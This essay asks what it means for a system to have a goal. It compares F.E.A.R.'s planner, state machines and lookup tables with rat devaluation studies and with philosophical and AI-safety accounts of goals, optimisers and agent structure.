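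During the sugar session, the two groups worked at similar rates. The rats that would be made ill by an immediate injection performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 in the other group. The next day, Balleine and colleagues gave both groups half an hour with the lever and chain but no reward. The rats that had received the immediate injection performed the second action less than the other group did, but the groups did not differ reliably on the first.

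In a further experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action but had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The action closest to the reward responds directly to the loss of value, while the earlier one changes only after the rat has tasted how bad the sugar water now is.

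If the guard's planner loses its goal, Reload and Shoot both drop out of the plan, because both were there to serve that goal. A rat can pass the devaluation test for one step of a sequence while temporarily failing it for another, which suggests that an animal's goal isn't always a single record that every step depends on.

### The guard under both criteria

The table compares the planner with the three-mode state machine, starting each time with the guard outside, its gun empty and the door free.

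| Change | Planner | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reload, Door, Shoot | Reload, Door, Shoot |
| Shoot no longer kills, and the action model includes this | Door, Punch | Reload, Door, Shoot |
| Punch no longer kills, and the action model includes this | Reload, Door, Shoot | Reload, Door, Shoot |
| Goal removed | no plan | Reload, Door, Shoot |

When Shoot stops working, the planner switches to punching, as it did when the player wore armour. It also drops Reload, which is more telling. A simple rule against broken actions could have removed Shoot, but Reload still loads the gun. The planner drops it because a loaded gun was useful only for shooting. The state machine has no action model to update, so its guard still loads a gun that can't hurt anybody.

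The change to Punch is a control, as the rats with an aversion to the free food were. It alters the table as much as the change to Shoot does, but the best plan never included Punch, so the plan should stay the same. If every change to the table disrupted the guard's behaviour, we would learn very little from the change to Shoot.

Removing the goal serves as the devaluation test. Without a goal, the planner returns no actions and the guard stands still, like Orkin's character without goals. If a programmer deletes TargetDead from the state machine, the guard it controls still reloads, walks in and shoots, but never stops shooting.

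By these criteria, the planner's guard is goal-directed, while the state machine's guard has something like a habit. A planner could also acquire such a habit if it saved the sequence Reload, Door, Shoot and replayed it later without searching.

### When the action model is out of date

These results depend on somebody updating the table. Suppose the player puts on bulletproof armour and nobody changes the action model's entry for Shoot. The guard reloads, walks in and fires, but the player survives. The goal remains unsatisfied, so the planner searches again. The guard is now inside with a loaded gun, and Shoot costs 1 while Punch costs 4, so the guard fires again and keeps doing so for as long as the player stays there.

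From the outside, this looks exactly like the guard that runs on a script. When a system acts on a goal but has a false belief about its own actions, a test that changes only the world will fail to detect the goal. Heyes and Dickinson's thirsty rats illustrate the same difficulty. Kenton and colleagues allow for such cases by requiring that the system know about the change.

*F.E.A.R.* handles the stuck door well because a programmer anticipated the failure and wrote code that records the result of the kick. But the effects of each action are fixed in the program, so Attack will always list a dead target as its effect. A soldier can learn that a particular door is stuck, but not that kicking doors is generally useless. Rats, however, adjust on their own when a lever stops making a difference.

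A small change would fix the toy guard. If it recorded a failed shot in working memory, as it does a failed push on the door, the planner would switch to Punch. But a programmer has to make that change for every kind of failure. State machines have a worse version of this problem, because the programmer must also write what the guard should do next.

### Goals as inner causes

All these tests assume that something inside the guard makes it act. In an influential 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argues that the reason for which a person acts is a cause of the action. The reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. Somebody can have such a reason and perform the action without doing it for that reason. Davidson argues that we need causation to explain the difference between having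 a reason and acting for it.

Suppose a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* has two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy, and either would send him through the same door. Only one of them was active when the planner produced the plan he is following, and a programmer can look up which one.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes systems with separate components for beliefs, desires and intentions, including an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Beliefs hold information about the world, desires represent the system's objectives, and intentions record the course of action it has chosen. The system needs a record of its intentions because reconsidering everything at each step takes too long, but if it never reconsiders, it risks completing a plan that no longer makes sense.

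In *F.E.A.R.*, working memory corresponds fairly well to beliefs, goals to desires, and the current plan to intentions. Rao and Georgeff would call the soldiers "open-minded", because a soldier gives up his plan if the facts change or if another goal becomes more relevant.

Desires are the one component that a system doesn't have to store. Rao and Georgeff note that it could compute its objectives on the spot, though Rao (1996) observes that working systems have tended to use data structures for all three attitudes. The first candidate feature, a goal representation, therefore needn't be stored permanently, as long as some part of the program specifies the outcome when the rest of the program needs it.

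Davidson himself saw that causation isn't enough to make an action intentional. He imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would have justified, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Something similar could happen in a program if a bug made the gun go off whenever someone stored TargetDead in the goal slot.

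Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causal path in general, but we can spell it out for a planner. The search reads the goal and finds actions whose listed effects lead to it, and the guard performs those actions because they are in the plan. But we can't infer from this one design what a rat or a person would need in place of the search.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have objected to the whole approach, and his objection seems harder to answer. In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) defends Ryle's view that attributing a belief to someone means placing their behaviour in a wider pattern of what they tend to do, think and feel. For example, Curry's niece confesses to her mother because she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. Curry accepts that she wouldn't have confessed without that belief, but denies that the explanation also requires a part of her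 mind that produced the confession.

If goals work the same way, "the guard is after the player" means that the guard would try the window if the door stuck, and its fists if bullets failed. The planner would then be one way of producing this pattern, and reading its code would only give us evidence that the pattern exists. Curry writes about how people ordinarily attribute beliefs, so the argument doesn't settle what a programmer should mean by a goal. But it does mean that anyone who thinks something could behave in the right way and still lack the goal has to argue for that view.

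A large enough list of answers would be such a case. While the target is alive, the toy guard can be in four situations: inside or outside, with its gun loaded or empty. Each of its five actions either works or doesn't, which gives 32 combinations. A list with 4 × 32 = 128 entries could give the planner's next move in every case. A guard using this list would skip reloading when bullets were useless, although no part of the list specified a dead target or compared two sequences of actions. On Ryle's view, this guard would be after the player as much as the planner's guard is, but on the inner-cause view it would have no goal of its own.

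Somebody could write those 128 entries in an afternoon. For *F.E.A.R.*, with 17 variables and 36 actions, the list would need 2⁵³ entries, or about nine quadrillion, even if every variable had only two values. If a character behaves sensibly across that many situations, some part of the program is almost certainly working out the steps rather than looking them up in a list, though not necessarily by the kind of search Orkin's team used.

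## Squad tactics that F.E.A.R. players saw and the program did not contain

The planner in *F.E.A.R.* works for one soldier at a time, but players were most impressed by how the soldiers worked together. According to Orkin's *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, developers tend to remember the game for its planner, while reviews and forum posts singled out the coordinated squads.

A separate part of the program, the coordinator, runs the squads. Every so often it regroups the soldiers by how close they are to one another, and each group can carry out at most one of four squad behaviours at a time.

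| Squad behaviour | What the soldiers do |
|---|---|
| Get-to-Cover | one fires at the player while those without valid cover move to it |
| Advance-Cover | one fires while the others move to valid cover closer to the player |
| Orderly-Advance | they move in single file, each covering the one in front, and the last faces backwards |
| Search | they split into pairs and cover each other as they search rooms |

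When the player's shots make one soldier's cover useless, Get-to-Cover can start if another soldier is free to shoot and the exposed one has other cover to move to. Each soldier's sensors already keep a list of nearby cover, so the coordinator doesn't have to search the map. It picks a spot from the exposed soldier's list, sends nobody else there, and orders that soldier to move and the other to shoot.

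Each soldier then weighs his order against his other goals. If the player throws a grenade at the new spot, fleeing may take priority over the order, and the squad behaviour fails. Orkin's team wrote simpler, ad hoc code for the squads. The covering fire was still real coordination, because the coordinator gave matching orders for one soldier to shoot and another to run.

### Flanking, reinforcements and shouted orders

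Players expected more than this, partly because the game's developer, Monolith, had promised it. Before the game's release, Monolith staff wrote in GameSpot's *F.E.A.R. Designer Diary #2* that soldiers would flank the player and call for backup. They also wrote that squad behaviour overrides a soldier's own movements, a stronger claim than Orkin made later. In 2006 Orkin listed flanking, coordinated strikes, retreats and reinforcements as complex squad behaviours, then admitted that the game had no complex squad behaviours.

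Soldiers who appeared to be flanking the player were moving to cover. If a wall stood between a soldier and the only valid cover he knew of, he might take a back route and come out at the player's side. Pincer attacks happened when Advance-Cover sent several soldiers forward and the obstacles in the level split them between left and right. Retreats came about in much the same way.

The last survivor of a squad would say that he needed reinforcements, but the developers had written nothing to bring them. The player met more soldiers later because the level already contained them, and assumed they were the reinforcements. Anyone who predicted from the call that more soldiers would appear was right, but the player would have met the same soldiers after shooting the man before he could speak.

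The coordinator sent the soldiers their orders silently, and the program chose their spoken lines after the squad behaviour had determined what everyone would do. The shouted orders therefore matched the soldiers' movements without causing them, though one player wrote on a forum that the soldiers gave each other orders and, even more impressively, carried them out.

Monolith's developers used speech to make players notice the coordination. They attached the lines to the code by hand, with a lot of trial and error, since a soldier might otherwise ask for the status of a comrade who had just lost his limbs in an explosion. They also had soldiers who stayed put under fire shout that they had nowhere to go, so that they wouldn't look stupid.

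### Prediction as the test of a goal

These mistakes are a good test of Dennett's intentional stance, which makes having a goal a matter of successful prediction. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance has four steps:

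1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals if those beliefs are true.

On this view, a system really has a belief or goal if that belief or goal is part of the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. Dennett argues that a lectern does not qualify. We could say that it wants to stay where it is and predict that it will, but we already knew it would stay put, so talk of its wishes adds no predictive power.

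A harder objection involves Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. If they don't need beliefs and desires to predict us, perhaps we have them only in the eyes of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond the same way to each. A Martian who follows the particles in one order doesn't see what it has in common with the others.

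In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account of what makes such a pattern real. He prints a frame of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks and adds some random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the blocks and then listing the errors takes fewer bits, as long as there aren't too many errors. Dennett proposes that a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

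The computer scientist John McCarthy had already defended ascribing beliefs to very simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that such an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His example was a thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. The philosopher John Searle called this his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers (quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024).

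McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the example because what ascription involves is clearest in the simplest case. He also thought that ascribing beliefs and goals to a program could help even someone who had its complete code, since the code doesn't reveal the program's state at a given moment and simulating it may take far too long. A programmer can often find a fault by asking what the program wrongly believes.

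When debugging *F.E.A.R.*, it matters which goal the programmer starts from. If a tester reports that a soldier failed to flank, the programmer will look for a flanking routine that doesn't exist. If the tester instead reports that the soldier failed to reach cover, the programmer can check which cover spots the program had listed for that soldier and whether the coordinator had sent another soldier there.

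McCarthy's criteria also cover what machines say. We should want a machine's assertions to be among its beliefs, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying, and we should prefer an account on which its messages further its goals. The soldier's line about having nowhere to go does well by this standard, because he does need to move and knows of no better position. The call for reinforcements does badly because, although the soldier may need help, he cannot get it by asking. The line serves only the developers' goal of impressing the player.

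### A crate straight ahead

To test the stance on the flanking soldiers, imagine a long hall with a soldier at one end and the player at the other. A side corridor connects the two ends, and a second soldier can provide covering fire. One observer expects the first soldier to flank the player, and another expects him to move up to the nearest free cover.

| Nearest free cover closer to the player | Expecting a flank | Expecting a move to cover | What he does |
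|---|---|---|---|
| At the far end of the corridor | corridor | corridor | corridor |
| Behind a crate in the hall, straight ahead | corridor | straight ahead | straight ahead |
| None | corridor | stays put | stays put |

In the first version of the level, both observers predict the soldier's behavior correctly, so watching him can't show whose theory is right. In the second, the corridor is still open but contains no cover, so the soldier runs straight at the crate, and the observer who expected a flank is wrong. That observer is wrong again in the third version, where Advance-Cover has no available destination for the soldier.

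A defender of the intentional stance can accept this result. On Dennett's view, the ascription that predicts better is the correct one, even if another sometimes works. Here, the goal of reaching cover predicts better than the goal of flanking. The players who saw flanking used the right method but ascribed the wrong goal, and testing more predictions was enough to show the mistake.

Dennett's later paper complicates this answer. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors, while Brown uses a more complicated one and makes fewer. Both may get rich, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them right.

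A player might defend flanking in the same way. Suppose the soldier goes round the side in 18 fights out of 20 and straight ahead in the other two. Listing his choices takes 20 bits. Describing them as "round the side, with two exceptions" takes about 12 bits, about 4 to give the number of exceptions and about 8 to identify which of the 190 possible pairs of fights they were. By Dennett's definition, the movement round the side is a real pattern.

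Even so, this isn't a tie of the kind Dennett has in mind, because Jones and Brown are stuck only if their failures have no pattern that either could use to improve. The flanking theory fails exactly when the free cover isn't round the side, so anyone who notices this can correct it to the theory that soldiers seek cover, which is no harder to use. The player did see soldiers coming round the side, but was wrong about what they were trying to do.

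The critic objects that a designer put the crate there. Monolith deliberately filled its levels with furniture for cover, windows to dive through and several entrances for flanking. An enemy running for cover in these levels often ends up at the player's side, so a player who believed the enemies were planning to flank could predict their moves very well for the whole game and still be wrong about the cause. Orkin's account of the code exposed the mistake. The critic can also cite Dennett, who accepts that predictions from the design stance are better than those from the intentional stance, though they usually take far more work.

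The defender can reply that the best interpretation has to cover what the soldier would do in levels that nobody has built. Dennett's stockbroker argument already relies on such possibilities, since its point is that other movements would have had the same effect. McCarthy also offers some help, because he prefers the more economical of two ascriptions that explain the same behaviour, and a soldier looking for cover needs fewer beliefs than one carrying out a joint plan of attack. A player might reach the right answer this way without seeing the crate.

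This defends the stance as an account of what makes an ascription correct, but the critic still has a point about evidence. If a goal has predicted the soldiers' behavior well in one set of levels, the reason may be how the designers arranged the furniture. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes more cautiously from Dennett's criterion that the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. On this reading, the players had good evidence for flanking but were unlucky. To do better, they would have had to look for situations in which a soldier seeking cover and a soldier trying to flank would take different routes.

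### One soldier or the whole squad

Most players probably attributed the flanking to the squad as a whole. A pincer attack needs at least two soldiers, and "they are trying to surround me" is a claim about what the soldiers are doing together.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have intentions beyond those of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes one view that people who act together, such as a crowd running to a shelter, form a group that literally has an intention. Searle rejects this view because it would imply a new group mind every time people did something together.

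List argues in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that a group can be an agent with goals of its own, but only if its organisation gives it beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them. The burden of proof is on whoever says that a group meets these conditions, because we generally presume that people are agents but not that groups are. List's example of a group that doesn't meet them is a stampede, which is best explained as a by-product of how individuals affect one another.

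List also describes aggregate attitudes, which merely summarise what the members think or want. "The soldiers want to kill the player" is true in this sense, because each of them has that goal. "The soldiers want to surround the player" isn't true even as a summary. In a pincer attack, the two soldiers are following orders to reach separate pieces of cover, and neither is trying to get the player between them.

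The coordinator comes closer to giving the squad a goal of its own. It assigns roles, tracks the soldiers' progress and detects whether the behaviour has succeeded. It seems fair to say that a squad running Get-to-Cover is trying to get its exposed members into cover, and this predicts that one soldier will keep firing while another runs. But the coordinator doesn't record which side of the player is exposed, and none of its behaviours has the goal of getting soldiers to both sides of him.

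The developers could have added a fifth squad behaviour, Surround, that finds cover on either side of the player and sends one soldier to each spot. The soldiers could stay as they are, each weighing his order against his other goals and planning his own route. The squad would then have a goal, surrounding the player, that none of its members had. If there were cover on both sides of the player as well as at the crate in the middle of the hall, Surround would send a soldier down the side corridor, whereas Advance-Cover could send him to the crate.

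An example from McCarthy's own house shows how much it can matter which part of a system one ascribes a belief or goal to. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Ascribing a single false belief to "the heating system" would not have helped the plumber work out which part to replace.

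During a pincer attack in *F.E.A.R.*, each soldier is trying to reach cover and the squad is trying to move up under covering fire, but neither is trying to surround the player. Anyone who says the enemy has a goal has to specify whether it belongs to a soldier or to the squad, because there can be excellent evidence that one has the goal when the other does not.

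## Stored plans in place of search

A planner gave each soldier in such a squad his own steps, but the plans were usually very short. For *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) modified the released code of *F.E.A.R.* to write every plan to a file, then finished the game several times and kept 17 sessions. Developers of *Killzone 3* and *Transformers: Fall of Cybertron* supplied similar files.

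| Game | Time played | Plans | Actions | Actions per plan | Share of the commonest repeated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F.E.A.R.* | 3 h 45 min | 6,679 | 9,781 | 1.5 | 35% |
| *Killzone 3* | 13 min | 2,349 | 6,371 | 2.7 | 5% |
| *Transformers* | 35 min | 8,751 | 19,187 | 2.2 | 21% |

In *F.E.A.R.*, 35% of the plans consist of going to a marked spot and then using the object there. In *Transformers*, the most common plan is to choose a new point to attack from and fly to it.

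Jacopin attributes the longer plans in the other two games to their HTN planners, which can add several steps at once. But the commonest action in *Killzone 3* has to do with the workings of the engine. It is called RememberActivePlan, and it occurs 2,355 times, or about once per plan. Without it, the average falls to 1.7 actions, which is close to the figure for *F.E.A.R.*

Repeated sequences are expected in an HTN planner because designers write the methods that produce them, but the planner in *F.E.A.R.* also kept arriving at the same sequences, which nobody had written. Jacopin therefore asks whether a game should store such plans in a table, indexed by the initial situation and the goal, and look them up instead of searching. One rat in *F.E.A.R.* received 393 plans, many of them long after the player had left it behind in a tunnel. Using a stored plan would have avoided those searches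 without any visible difference. Orkin had already conceded that no single behaviour in the game required a planner.

However, the files don't show that the searches were pointless. A soldier who shoots from where he stands has a plan of one action, but the planner may have rejected a plan to shoot from cover first, and the files contain only the plans it chose. They also leave out the goal and the initial situation, which would index Jacopin's table, so the 2,355 uses of the most common plan might have needed a handful of entries or several hundred.

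### Search as the criterion

If the studio had stored the rat's plans and deleted its planner, the rat would have moved exactly as before, but on one influential definition it would no longer have been pursuing a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The paper distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, its purpose, from what it optimises for, its goal.

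Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle even though it was the designer who searched for a good way to do so. They say much the same of most living things. Plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, whereas human brains also run their own searches and so produce behaviour that is new to evolution, such as building computers.

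The definition is meant to help predict what a trained system will do in unfamiliar conditions. A system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing that objective when its surroundings change. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to do this, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

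*Halo 2* gives some reason to doubt that search is sufficient for calling a system goal-directed. Its search for a spot to shoot from has an objective, but does not affect whether a character fights or runs away. A search justifies ascribing a goal only for the choices it controls.

### A planner with nothing to compare

A planner that works without search makes it easier to judge whether search is necessary. *Planning for millions of NPCs in Real-Time*, by Prévost, Cardon and colleagues, describes an algorithm that takes a goal and a set of actions and builds a plan directly. It works only if each action changes exactly one variable, no two actions set the same variable to the same value, and the plan never needs the same action twice. The first two conditions leave only one way to bring about any given change.

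One of their examples is a horse breeder based on a character in *Red Dead Redemption 2*, who waters and feeds his horses.

| Action | What it changes | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| TakeHaystack | hay: stored → in hands | bucket on the floor |
| StoreHaystack | hay: in hands → stored | |
| FillFeeder | hay: in hands → in feeder | bucket on the floor |
| TakeBucket | bucket: on the floor → in hands | hay stored |
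| DropBucket | bucket: in hands → on the floor | |
| FillBucket | water: in source → in bucket | bucket in hands |
| FillTrough | water: in bucket → in trough | bucket in hands |

The hay starts in storage, the bucket on the floor and the water in its source. The goal is to have the water in the trough and everything else as it was.

1. The algorithm compares the start with the goal. Only the water differs, and only one chain of actions gets it from the source to the trough: FillBucket, FillTrough.
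2. It checks what else those actions need. Both need the bucket in the breeder's hands, so it adds TakeBucket before them. The goal has the bucket on the floor, so it also adds DropBucket. Dropping the bucket too early would make filling impossible, so DropBucket has to come after both.
3. It sorts the actions into an order that respects these constraints: TakeBucket, FillBucket, FillTrough, DropBucket.

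If the goal also includes hay in the feeder, the breeder always sees to the water first, because he can't pick up the bucket once the hay has moved from storage to the feeder.

The toy guard breaks the second restriction twice, because Door and Window both put it inside and Shoot and Punch both kill the target. Suppose a designer merges Door and Window into a single action, GetInside, and removes Punch. The goal has to give a value for every variable, so it becomes "target dead, guard inside, gun loaded". All three variables have to change, so the program selects Shoot, GetInside and Reload. Shoot needs the guard inside with a loaded gun, so it comes last. Reload needs the guard outside, so it comes before GetInside. The program arrives at Reload, GetInside, Shoot without ever evaluating a plan in which the guard goes in with an empty gun.

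This guard has a goal representation and an action model, and it is retargetable. If the goal changes to "target alive, guard inside, gun loaded", the algorithm returns Reload, GetInside, a combination that the toy HTN planner could not produce without a new method. If the action model no longer lists a dead target as the effect of Shoot, the algorithm finds no way to reach the original goal, so the guard stays where it is, whereas the state machine's guard loaded a useless gun.

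If "search" included working backwards from a goal with only one branch at every step, it would cover any calculation that starts from a goal, and the definition would no longer pick out systems that compare alternatives. If search means comparing alternatives, the guard isn't an optimiser, but it still responds to its goal and to the effects of its actions in the way that the stricter definitions of goal-directedness require.

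Some part of the program still has to compare the door and the window when the guard carries out GetInside. Prévost and colleagues recommend this arrangement, in which a plan can contain a general action such as "defend" and the program picks the kind of defence later. They also leave movement to a separate route-finder, which *F.E.A.R.* also used to choose between the door and the window.

The algorithm was designed for speed. On a desktop processor, it provided plans of up to ten actions for 3.4 million characters in less than 1.5 milliseconds. That is about 0.4 nanoseconds per plan, or between one and two cycles of a 3.7-gigahertz processor core. It seems unlikely that even eight cores could build each plan from scratch that quickly. The characters in one benchmark shared one starting state and eight goals, and those in another shared six starting states and one goal. A table with 14 entries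 would have covered every plan in both, so the timings may partly reflect the computer avoiding repeated work.

### The guard's plans in a table

The toy planner with all five actions is easy to turn into a table. Its world has four yes-or-no variables: whether the guard is inside, the gun is loaded, the target is dead, and there is a note that the door is stuck. Each goal therefore has 2⁴ = 16 situations. A programmer can run the planner once in each situation, record the first action of each plan in the table, and delete the planner.

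With the goal TargetDead, eight of the entries say to do nothing, because the target is already dead. The other eight are as follows.

| Position | Gun | Note that the door is stuck | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | empty | no | Reload |
| Outside | empty | yes | Reload |
| Outside | loaded | no | Door |
| Outside | loaded | yes | Window |
| Inside | empty | yes or no | Punch |
| Inside | loaded | yes or no | Shoot |

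Storing one action for each situation is better than storing a whole plan. If the door stuck, a guard that had stored the sequence Reload, Door, Shoot would have no stored response, whereas a guard with an action for each situation would look up its new situation and go to the window.

The table has no entries for changes in what the actions do. To cover those, the programmer could allow each of the five actions to be present or absent, which multiplies the 16 situations by 2⁵ and gives 512 entries. (The earlier 128-entry list is a smaller version that leaves out the dead targets and the note about the door.) In the comparison below, the guard starts outside with an empty gun unless the change alters that, and every program that can store the information about the change receives it.

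| Change | Planner | 16 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door sticks after the guard has reloaded | Window, Shoot | Window, Shoot | Window, Shoot |
| Guard starts inside | Punch | Punch | Punch |
| Shoot no longer kills | Door, Punch | Reload, Door, Shoot | Door, Punch |
| Cost of Window falls from 3 to 0.5 | Reload, Window, Shoot | Reload, Door, Shoot | Reload, Door, Shoot |
| New action: a grenade that kills from outside, at a cost of 1 | Grenade | Reload, Door, Shoot | Reload, Door, Shoot |
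| Goal becomes "gun loaded and guard inside" | Reload, Door | Reload, Door, Shoot | Reload, Door, Shoot |

Both tables still work after any disturbance that only moves the guard from one listed situation to another. The larger one also still works after the loss of an action. Somebody has to fill in either table again before it can handle a new cost, action or goal.

The programmer could add more goals in advance. If a goal can require each of the first three variables to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, there are 3³ − 1 = 26 possible goals. The larger table then grows to 26 × 512 = 13,312 entries. The guard can't achieve some of these goals, such as bringing the target back to life, but they still need entries.

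A table of stored plans becomes too large sooner with some kinds of change than with others. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 1,048,576 situations for a single goal if every action is always available. A console could store an entry for each situation, and the planner would compute the entries. But if any of 36 actions might also be unavailable, as in *F.E.A.R.*, the table needs about 69 billion entries for each situation, one for every combination of available actions.

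Jacopin imagines an AI engine that can both search for plans and fetch stored ones. Such an engine would look in the table first and search only when it found no entry. Developers would have to make sure it discarded old entries when an action changed. Otherwise the guard would keep fetching Reload, Door, Shoot after bullets had stopped working.

The 16-entry table, sometimes treated as a planner without the search, also lacks other parts of a planner. TargetDead appears only as a condition for doing nothing, and the program no longer records what each action changes. If we feel that the table's guard has no goal, we can't tell from this case which loss is responsible. The algorithm of Prévost and colleagues removes only the comparison of alternatives, which leaves the case for ascribing a goal almost as strong.

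### Reacting without planning

Robotics researchers argued about stored responses long before *F.E.A.R.* In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed universal plans, which specify in advance what a robot should do in every situation it might meet on the way to a goal. A program works out the responses from descriptions of the actions, as the toy planner does when it fills in the table. If a disturbance puts the robot in another of the listed situations, it can recover without pausing to plan.

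Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables, so universal plans would be far too large for most realistic problems. A defender can answer that the plans don't have to be stored as plain lists. For example, the guard's 16 entries shrink to five short rules and an instruction to stop. Most possible tables can't be shortened like this, because there are far more tables than short sets of rules, but a table derived from a goal isn't random, so it may be one of those that can.

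Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi, also from 1987, used a well-chosen set of rules to play an arcade game in which a penguin slides blocks of ice at hostile bees. Pengi had no planner and did not keep a description of every object on the screen. Its rules referred to things by their role in the action, such as the bee it was chasing, so one rule covered any bee in any position, however many there were.

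Someone watching Pengi could reasonably say that the penguin was trying to crush a bee, and would predict its moves well. But to give the penguin a different aim, a programmer would have had to change the rules. In that respect it resembles a character in *Halo 2* more than a soldier in *F.E.A.R.*

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling combined explicit goals with fast reactions in a different way. With the tools they developed in the 1980s, a designer could write down a robot's goals and rules for reducing them to simpler ones, and a compiler would turn these into a fixed circuit that chose an action at every moment. The circuit didn't need to store the goal or reason about it. The designer could get a different outcome by editing the goal and compiling again, but the running robot could not be retargeted in the same way.

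### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, and still only one of them might be intelligent.

Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Judges are easy to fool. One program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and "everybody", and the programmer's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore improves the test on the behaviourist's behalf by defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers to any remarks, including ones that no judge thinks of making.

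The machine in Block's argument passes even this version. Its programmers list every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one side talks sensibly. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would answer any question as well as a person, but Block thinks the machine obviously has no intelligence.

Block's view still allows for minds that work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose psychology reflects a different series of engineering choices, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. If the same holds for goals, then planners that search backwards, search forwards or follow the method of Prévost and colleagues could all have goals, and only the table would be excluded.

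*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A similar reply works well for the toy guard. We can explain what is wrong with the 512-entry table by pointing to what its guard would do if somebody gave it a grenade, without looking at how the program stores its answers.

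The reply becomes harder to use as the table grows. A programmer could add entries for the grenade and any other change somebody mentions, until the guard matched the planner in every case both sides had agreed to consider. Anyone who still denied that the guard had a goal would have to reject Ryle's view and agree with Block that the inner process matters in itself.

### The agent structure problem

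Perhaps only certain kinds of structure could produce behaviour this flexible in a program small enough to exist. *Agent structure problem*, a short online introduction, describes the conjecture that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. It calls the conjecture "pre-formal" because researchers haven't yet defined its terms well enough to prove it.

Scott Garrabrant raised the question on the forum LessWrong in 2019. John Wentworth took it up in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (johnswentworth, 2022) and offered a bounty for progress, and Alex Altair published an attempt to formalize it in 2024. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of these discussions, notes that agent-like structure usually involves some kind of search. Fuller descriptions add a model of the world and a representation of what the agent values, and *F.E.A.R.*'s planner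 has all three features.

*Behavior versus structure* explains why AI safety researchers care about structure as well as behaviour. A system that has behaved like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, but a system with the structure of an agent will.

Lookup tables are the natural counterexample to the conjecture, and limiting the program's length is one way to exclude them. A table that depends on everything observed so far needs a row for every possible history. With two possible observations at each step, that is over a million rows after 20 steps. A program that does equally well in a few thousand lines must exploit some regularity, and the hope is that the best one to exploit is the one an agent would use.

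A length limit doesn't help in a simple world. The toy guard's five rules are shorter than any planner, and a robot can get through any maze without loops by following the wall on its left, which involves no planning. The conjecture is plausible only if the system has to do well in a wide enough range of environments that no such simple rules work in all of them.

Another reply concerns where the table came from. Nobody could write a huge table of sensible responses by chance. Some process had to find the right entries, and perhaps only something with the structure of an agent could do that. The conjecture then becomes that agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure either in the program itself or somewhere in its causal history. The toy table fits this version because a planner with the goal TargetDead computed every entry.

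This may well be true, and it explains why the entries work so well together. But it has the same drawback as counting the ghosts in *Pac-Man* together with their programmers. If bullets stopped working, the planner that filled in the table would have chosen a different action, but the guard would still fire at the player.

### What an agent's choices reveal about the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to one part of the conjecture. It shows that any system that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. A model here means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

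The system receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and n is called its depth. For every goal up to that depth, the system must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, where δ is its failure rate. One can then work out an estimate P̂ from the system's choices alone, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

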